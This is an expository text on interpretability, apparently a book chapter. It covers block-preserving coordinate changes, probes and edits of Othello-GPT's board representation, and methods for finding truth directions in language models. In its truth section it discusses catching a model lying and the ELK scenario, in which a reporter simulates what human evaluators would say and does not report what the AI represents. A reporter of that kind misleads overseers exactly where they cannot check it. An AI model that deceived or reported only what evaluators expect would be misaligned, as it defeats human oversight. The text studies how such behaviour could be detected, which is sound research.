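*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* identifies which changes of coordinates preserve the effects of interventions. It considers a causal abstraction in which each concept depends on one block of coordinates and setting the block sets the concept. It proves that any invertible change within a block, followed by any reordering of coordinates, preserves every abstraction built on those blocks, as long as the researcher tracks which coordinates belong to which block. Any other invertible change breaks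 at least one such abstraction.

Suppose X1 and X2 are separate one-bit blocks, each standing for its own concept. We can mix them by defining new coordinates Y1 = X1 XOR X2, which is 1 when the two bits differ, and Y2 = X2. No information is lost, since X1 = Y1 XOR Y2. But to set X1 to 0 without changing X2, a researcher now has to copy Y2 into Y1 instead of writing a fixed value. Reading the first concept also requires both coordinates, and reading the second requires Y2, so the two concepts no longer have separate blocks.

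Bob's label for the flower boxes in the condensation example, "either tulips in bud or sunflowers in bloom", is a mixture of this kind. Setting it to a fixed value would put tulips in bud and sunflowers in bloom, so a label can match in information without letting us change one concept on its own.

Some mixtures don't change a particular concept. For example, if the first concept is X1 XOR X2, adding the same bit from another block to both X1 and X2 leaves it unchanged, because the added bit cancels. The theorem guarantees only that such a mixture will break some other abstraction on the same blocks.

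The paper illustrates the theorem with small autoencoders trained on artificial data that had two known blocks. Four of ten additional autoencoders reconstructed the data well enough to be kept. Edits to a concept in a reference autoencoder carried over to all four, with a normalised error of at most 0.012, against about 0.008 for reconstruction without an edit. The experimenters used labelled examples to identify which block held which concept, and the autoencoders' design matched the way the data were made. In a language model nobody supplies the blocks, and the theorem doesn't provide a way to find them.

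## Two concepts taken through the tests: a game board and the truth of a statement

A short program can compute a board game position from the list of moves, so a researcher looking for the board in a network's activations can check every answer. No such program exists for the truth of statements in general. Four questions apply to both concepts: which variable the network and a person should share, whether the activations carry it, whether the network uses it, and which other variable would produce the same results.

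### The board in Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from the squares played so far. They gave it no information about the rules or the existence of a board. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on a much smaller collection of championship games.

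The top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time for the version trained on random games and 5.17% for the version trained on championship games, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorising games can't explain the low error rates. Li and colleagues trained another network on data that excluded every game starting with one particular opening move, a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

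#### Which variable the moves require

The board is the obvious candidate for a variable shared between the moves so far (X1) and the moves still to come (X2). When players choose at random among legal moves, the board and whose turn it is mediate exactly between X1 and X2. But the board fails redundancy, because the later moves don't determine it. When one empty square remains, for example, the last move reveals almost nothing about the colours of most discs. So the theory of natural latents doesn't guarantee that a perfect predictor contains the whole board. A transformer can also access the full list of moves so far at every step, so its activations at any one position need only determine which moves are legal next.

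The theory also helps in choosing how to describe the board. If we swap the colour of every disc and whose turn it is, the legal moves stay the same. A description that calls each disc "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) or "yours" therefore mediates as well as one that calls it black or white, but leaves out a detail that doesn't affect later moves. Li and colleagues nevertheless labelled the squares black, white or empty, as most people would.

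#### What the probes found

Li and colleagues trained one probe per square. The table gives the lowest error rate that each kind of probe reached in any layer.

| Probe | Untrained network | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| With one hidden layer | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

About 53% of the squares were empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would get about 23.5% of squares wrong. The linear probes did little better than this, even on the trained networks. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but in an essentially nonlinear way.

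In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty". A linear probe on the same network then reached up to 99.6% accuracy, while a linear probe for black and white stayed at about 75%.

Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it doesn't, and let t be 1 if that player is black and −1 if white. The disc is black exactly when m × t = 1. A linear probe can add m and t but can't multiply them, and neither one alone indicates the colour. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product, so it succeeds with the black and white labels by doing a step the network didn't need. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's, which fits the relative coding. They warn against "projecting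 our preconceptions". Anyone who had used only linear probes and only the black and white labels would have concluded that the network didn't represent the board.

A high probe score still needs to be compared with a baseline. Nanda and colleagues report about 35% for a linear probe on an untrained network, which is hard to interpret because always choosing each square's most likely state gives 62%. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) gives a more demanding baseline. Garg trained classifiers on summaries of the moves that record who placed each disc and when, but leave out all flips. These classifiers measure how well a probe could do if the network tracked only placement.

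With black and white labels, placement alone gave 80% accuracy, more than the linear probe's 74%. Placement therefore explains the probe's result, so that result doesn't show that the network computes captures. With the relative labels, placement gave only 81%, so it doesn't explain the linear probe's 99%, which closes 92% of the gap between the placement baseline and a perfect score.

#### Editing the board

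To test whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues chose a new board that differed from the original by one square. They adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the nonlinear probe's output matched the new board, then let the network continue its computation. They compared the new board's N legal moves with the network's N most likely predictions, counting the illegal moves included and the legal ones left out. Measured against the new board, the edited network made 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 for its original predictions. On boards that no legal game could produce, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

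Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding the linear probe's direction for a square to the activations. Flipping a disc gave 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit, and erasing one gave 0.02, compared with 2.73. Both teams edited several layers, partly because later layers can otherwise restore the square's original state from information the edit didn't reach.

These results are harder to produce by accident than the steering results in earlier sections, where the output was often a choice between two words. Changing one square makes different moves legal depending on the other 63, so a direction that simply made certain moves more likely would fail in most games. The edits work because later layers combine the altered square with the rest of the board, as the rules require.

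Later work clarifies what the edited variable is. A linear probe for the whole board uses 192 separate directions, one for each of three states on 64 squares. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, found that these directions share a structure. Their probe learns one vector r for each square and one vector f for each state. It converts the activation into a matrix B and scores a state c on a square s as

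score = r(s)ᵀ B f(c).

This probe reached 99% accuracy with 57.5% as many parameters as the linear one. The vectors for the states needed only two dimensions, one separating empty squares from occupied ones and the other separating "mine" from "yours". Edits made through the probe left almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once. The network's representation is therefore better described as a board with contents than as a list of 192 unrelated features.

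Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained transformers on two games at once. In one variant, a move turns over only the outermost two trapped discs, and in another, the trapped discs disappear. Directions from a probe trained on ordinary Othello could edit the board in either variant nearly as well as directions from a probe trained on the variant itself. In a third variant, the researchers scrambled the names of the squares. The probes' directions for the two vocabularies then looked unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03, but a single rotation per layer raised it to 0.98. The same procedure gave 0.68 for shuffled directions, so the shared structure is real but weaker than one would infer from the 0.98 alone.

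The board also appears in other architectures. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of GPT-2, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy using a method that needs no labelled examples, and found that the models had learned very similar features.

#### Many local rules

A person would update the board one move at a time, which can take 60 steps. Othello-GPT has eight layers, and it can't pass the board it computed after one move back to its early layers for the next move. It seems to compute the board with many small rules that apply in parallel. One neuron implements roughly this rule: if the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule ignores who owned the discs, so it is sometimes wrong, and later layers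 have to correct it.

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) searched for such rules by fitting small decision trees that predict each neuron's activation from the board and the last move. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, a tree with at most four successive tests explained more than 70% of the variance in activation. Many of these neurons detect a pattern that makes a particular move legal, such as a diagonal line of the opponent's discs.

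They then switched off the neurons for one pattern. For squares outside the central 4-by-4 area, the probability of the move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 0.8% of positions where a different pattern made it legal. The neurons therefore have the specific effect expected from their rules, but in most positions the probability did not fall that far, so other mechanisms must contribute.

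A large collection of rules of this kind can compute a board, and the probes and edits suggest that this one does. Some researchers treat such rules as evidence that the network has no coherent model of the game, but how the network computes the board is a separate question from whether it has one. The rules make errors likely in unusual positions and could lead the network to misrepresent a square, as Harding's third condition requires. The probes become less accurate late in the game, and Cao, Hindupur and Ba found in *From States to Dynamics* (2026) that the probability of an illegal move also rises, to 7.1% at move 58. These two trends alone don't establish misrepresentation, but it would be good evidence if the illegal moves were legal on the incorrect boards that the probes decode.

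#### Boards or sets of legal moves?

The most serious rival variable is the set of legal next moves. Many different board positions allow the same moves, and training a network only to predict the next move does not directly require it to distinguish those positions.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested what trained networks carry over to new tasks. They assigned a 0 or a 1 to each board at random, fine-tuned a network on a few examples, and repeated this with many random assignments. A network that organises games by their boards should give the same answer for two lists of moves that lead to the same board, and should often give different answers when the boards differ. The transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 on the first measure, and one that started from random weights scored 0.71. On the second, the scores were 0.62 and 0.84. Learning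 to predict moves had not made the transformer rely more on the board. Its answers for two different boards were also more alike when the boards had the same legal moves.

Nanda and colleagues found a related pattern inside Othello-GPT. From about the middle of the game, the network sometimes computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board became readable, and this happened more often as the game went on. We would expect this if the network can sometimes compute the legal moves without all the details of the board. Editing the board state in the activations still worked late in the game, though, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edit.

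The set of legal moves can't explain the probe results, because the probes read nearly every square correctly, including squares that don't affect the next move. It can't explain the edits either, because editing the same square along the same direction has different effects in different games. So Othello-GPT represents the board and uses it to predict moves. Vafa and colleagues instead measured what a network learns easily when its weights change. By that measure, the board seems to matter much less than its legal moves.

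The conclusion also depends on the training data, because two networks with the same architecture, trained on the same game, can differ in how faithfully they represent the game. Cao and colleagues recount an earlier finding that a network trained on championship games does not treat the same board as the same state, and may predict a move after one opening but not after another that leads to the same position. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe misclassified 9.4% of squares in their championship network.

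### The truth of a statement

Someone who could tell from a language model's activations whether it represents a statement as true could catch it lying, or ask it about matters that people can't check. The Othello researchers knew the rules of the game and could label any position, but with truth it is hard even to say which variable the labels define.

#### Direct translators and human simulators

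Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the problem in their 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. Its developers train a second system, the reporter, to use the AI's activations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People watch the footage and supply the correct answers for training.

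The reporter could learn to be a direct translator, which reports whatever the AI represents about the diamond, or a human simulator, which predicts what a person watching the footage would say. The two agree whenever the people who label the examples are right, so both would be equally accurate on a training set with correct labels. They disagree if a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera. The direct translator would then report that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator would report that it is still there.

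A preference for simple reporters doesn't solve the problem, because if the AI's model of the world is very different from a person's, translating it may be more complicated than simulating the person. The direct translator is a faithful mapping in the sense used here, while the human simulator maps to another real variable that correlates with the concept.

Language models raise the same difficulty, because their observables are mostly passages of text that people wrote. Two encyclopaedias agree about the capital of France because their writers know it, so what people take to be true explains the agreement at least as well as the truth does. Common belief and truth differ only where people are mistaken or ignorant. If X1 and X2 are passages of human text, common belief seems to be a better candidate for a natural latent than truth. A model might still represent truth separately, for example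 because truth helps to predict corrections and the results of experiments, but we can't assume that it does.

#### Contrast-consistent search

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Collin Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), an early method that tried to do without human labels. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

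For each yes-or-no question, they wrote one version that ended with "yes", x⁺, and another that ended with "no", x⁻. They recorded a model's activations for both. Then they subtracted the average activation of all the "yes" versions from each "yes" version, and did the same for "no", so that a probe couldn't simply read which word came last. Finally, they trained a linear probe p, whose output lies between 0 and 1, to minimise the average of

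L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small if at least one of them is near 0, which stops the probe from giving 0.5 for everything. For example, if p gives 0.9 to the "yes" version and 0.2 to the "no" version, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it gives 0.5 to both, the loss is 0.25. The method doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", because a perfectly consistent probe has the same loss if each of its probabilities is subtracted from 1.

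Across six models and ten datasets, CCS was on average 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. It also stayed accurate when a misleading prompt made a model answer wrongly. These results suggested that the activations held better information than the output.

The loss, however, isn't specific to truth. Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) that a probe can minimize it using any property that belongs to exactly one of a statement and its negation. Being commonly believed is one such property, at least where most people agree. In their tests, CCS probes reached a low loss but classified statements poorly. Probes trained with labels on ordinary statements also failed on negated ones.

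Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proved a stronger result in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*. Let g be any yes-or-no feature of the questions, equal to 1 or 0. Define a probe by p(x⁺) = g and p(x⁻) = 1 − g. The two outputs add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero. Minimizing the CCS loss therefore doesn't favor a probe for truth over a probe for any other yes-or-no feature of the questions.

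Like the theorem about unrestricted alignment maps, the proof allows probes of any form, so its result might not have held for linear probes. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments in which they added "banana" to the end of some prompts and "shed" to the rest, and the probe often learned to distinguish the two words. They also added the opinion of a character called Alice to film reviews, and the probe tended to classify the reviews by Alice's opinion instead of by whether they were positive. A truth probe must be consistent, but these failures show that looking for consistency is a poor way to find one.

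#### A direction for truth

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark returned to labelled examples in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). They used simple statements that nobody disputes, such as where a city is, which of two numbers is larger, or what a Spanish word means in English. When they plotted the activations of Llama 2 models along the directions of greatest variation, the true and false statements often formed separate clusters. Their preferred probe, which they called mass-mean, uses the line between the centres of the two clusters:

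θ = (average activation of true statements) − (average activation of false statements).

To test whether the model used this direction, they gave it several statements labelled "TRUE" or "FALSE" and asked it to label another. Adding θ to the activations for a false statement made the model more likely to label it "TRUE", and subtracting θ from the activations for a true statement made "FALSE" more likely. Directions from logistic regression classified statements about as well but had weaker effects.

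The researchers also tested one rival explanation, that the probe was detecting how probable the text was. Among the negated statements, true ones tended to be less probable than false ones, so a probe for probability would have given the wrong answers. They acknowledged that they couldn't distinguish true statements from commonly believed or easily verified ones, because all their statements were uncontroversial.

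Garg later compared their results with classifiers given only the wording of the statements. For most types of statement, these classifiers predicted truth no better than guessing, but for comparisons of numbers they were at least 97% accurate. Transfer from one type of statement to another is a better test. The table gives the accuracy of the wording classifiers and of the published mass-mean probes.

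| Trained on | Tested on | Wording only | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Translations | 49% | 97% | 97% |
| Cities, plain and negated | Negated translations | 50% | 96% | 99% |
| Cities, plain only | Negated cities | 35% | 75% | 37% |
| "Larger than" only | "Smaller than" | 0% | 7% | 55% |

The order of the numbers can explain the last row. A classifier trained on "larger than" statements can learn to call a statement true when the larger number comes first. That rule gets every "smaller than" statement wrong, and the smaller model's probe did almost as badly. In the row above, the larger model's 37% is what we might see if the probe mainly detected whether the city and the country belong together, since adding "not" reverses the truth of the statement but leaves that association unchanged. Both successful transfers used training data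 that included statements and their opposites, which breaks these correlations. A truth probe may therefore generalise very well or fail completely on the same model, depending on what else correlates with truth in its training data.

#### Do truth probes generalise?

Later studies suggest that the layer matters too. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple facts separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. But when tested on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one, while the same kind of probe handled negation well in the middle layers. This difference could not be seen from the probes' accuracy on simple facts. Early layers may represent whether the parts of a statement belong together, and later ones whether the whole statement is true.

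*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports more positive results. Its probes generalised well across logical transformations of statements and to question answering. It also concludes that simple supervised probes can find a truth direction when the model represents truth distinctly.

The two studies are compatible if probes generalise only when researchers choose a suitable layer and include negated statements in the training data. But statements about cities and translations are far simpler than the questions people most want to ask a model. The published scores that Garg rechecked come from Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, so they are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026. Probes for deception, a closely related concept, also transferred unevenly between datasets.

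#### Four standards for belief

A probe's accuracy isn't enough to show that a model believes what the probe reads. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards that a representation should meet, each to some degree, to count as a belief.

1. Accuracy. The representation should be right about most things in subjects where we have reason to expect the model to be well informed. A system that was wrong about nearly everything would give us little reason to attribute beliefs to it.
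2. Coherence. The representation should respect logical relations. If a model gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.9, it should give the negation about 0.1.
3. Uniformity. The model should represent truth in the same way across subjects. If a researcher needs one direction for cities and another for chemistry, neither is a general representation of belief.
4. Use. The representation should affect what the model does, as Harding's second condition also requires.

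The evidence on truth directions is mixed by these standards. The best probes are accurate on simple facts. They fail coherence badly in early layers, where they reverse the answers for negated statements, but do much better in the middle layers. The transfer from numbers to translations supports uniformity, while the failures in the table count against it for probes with narrower training data. The evidence for use is that adding the direction changes how a model labels statements, but labeling is a choice between two words, which earlier sections showed to be easy to steer for the wrong reason. A more demanding test would change whether the model treats one fact as true and check whether its answers to related questions change too, as editing one square changes the legal moves elsewhere on the board.

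CCS shows why a single standard is not enough. Its loss rewards a form of coherence, and a probe that detects the word "banana" satisfies it perfectly without accurately separating true statements from false ones. Also requiring accuracy rules out the banana probe, but not a probe that detects whether a statement is commonly believed.

#### Common belief and the human evaluator

Common belief could nearly meet all four standards. It is accurate about uncontroversial facts, mostly coherent, spread across every subject and useful for predicting text. If common belief is wrong about 20 of the 1,000 statements in a test set, a probe that reads only common belief will score 98%, about the same as the successful transfers in Garg's comparison. To separate truth from common belief, researchers need false statements that most people believe and true statements that most people reject. On a test set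 made up entirely of such statements, a probe for truth would score 100% and a probe for common belief would score 0%.

Such a test would not detect a human simulator. A probe that predicted what the experimenters would say would also score 100%, because the experimenters know that these beliefs are misconceptions. It would fail only on questions the experimenters get wrong, and they have no correct labels for those questions.

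Researchers can get round this by simulating a less informed evaluator. This is easy in Othello because the rules determine the correct answers. Suppose an evaluator remembers who placed each disc but never notices when one changes colour. A researcher could train a probe only on squares where this evaluator is right, then test it on squares where the evaluator is wrong. A direct translator would report the disc's current owner and a human simulator would report the player who placed it, so the researcher could tell which one the probe had learned. The same design works for language models if an expert can correct the less informed evaluator's mistakes. On questions that no expert can answer, researchers would have to assume that the probe behaves as it did on the questions they could check.
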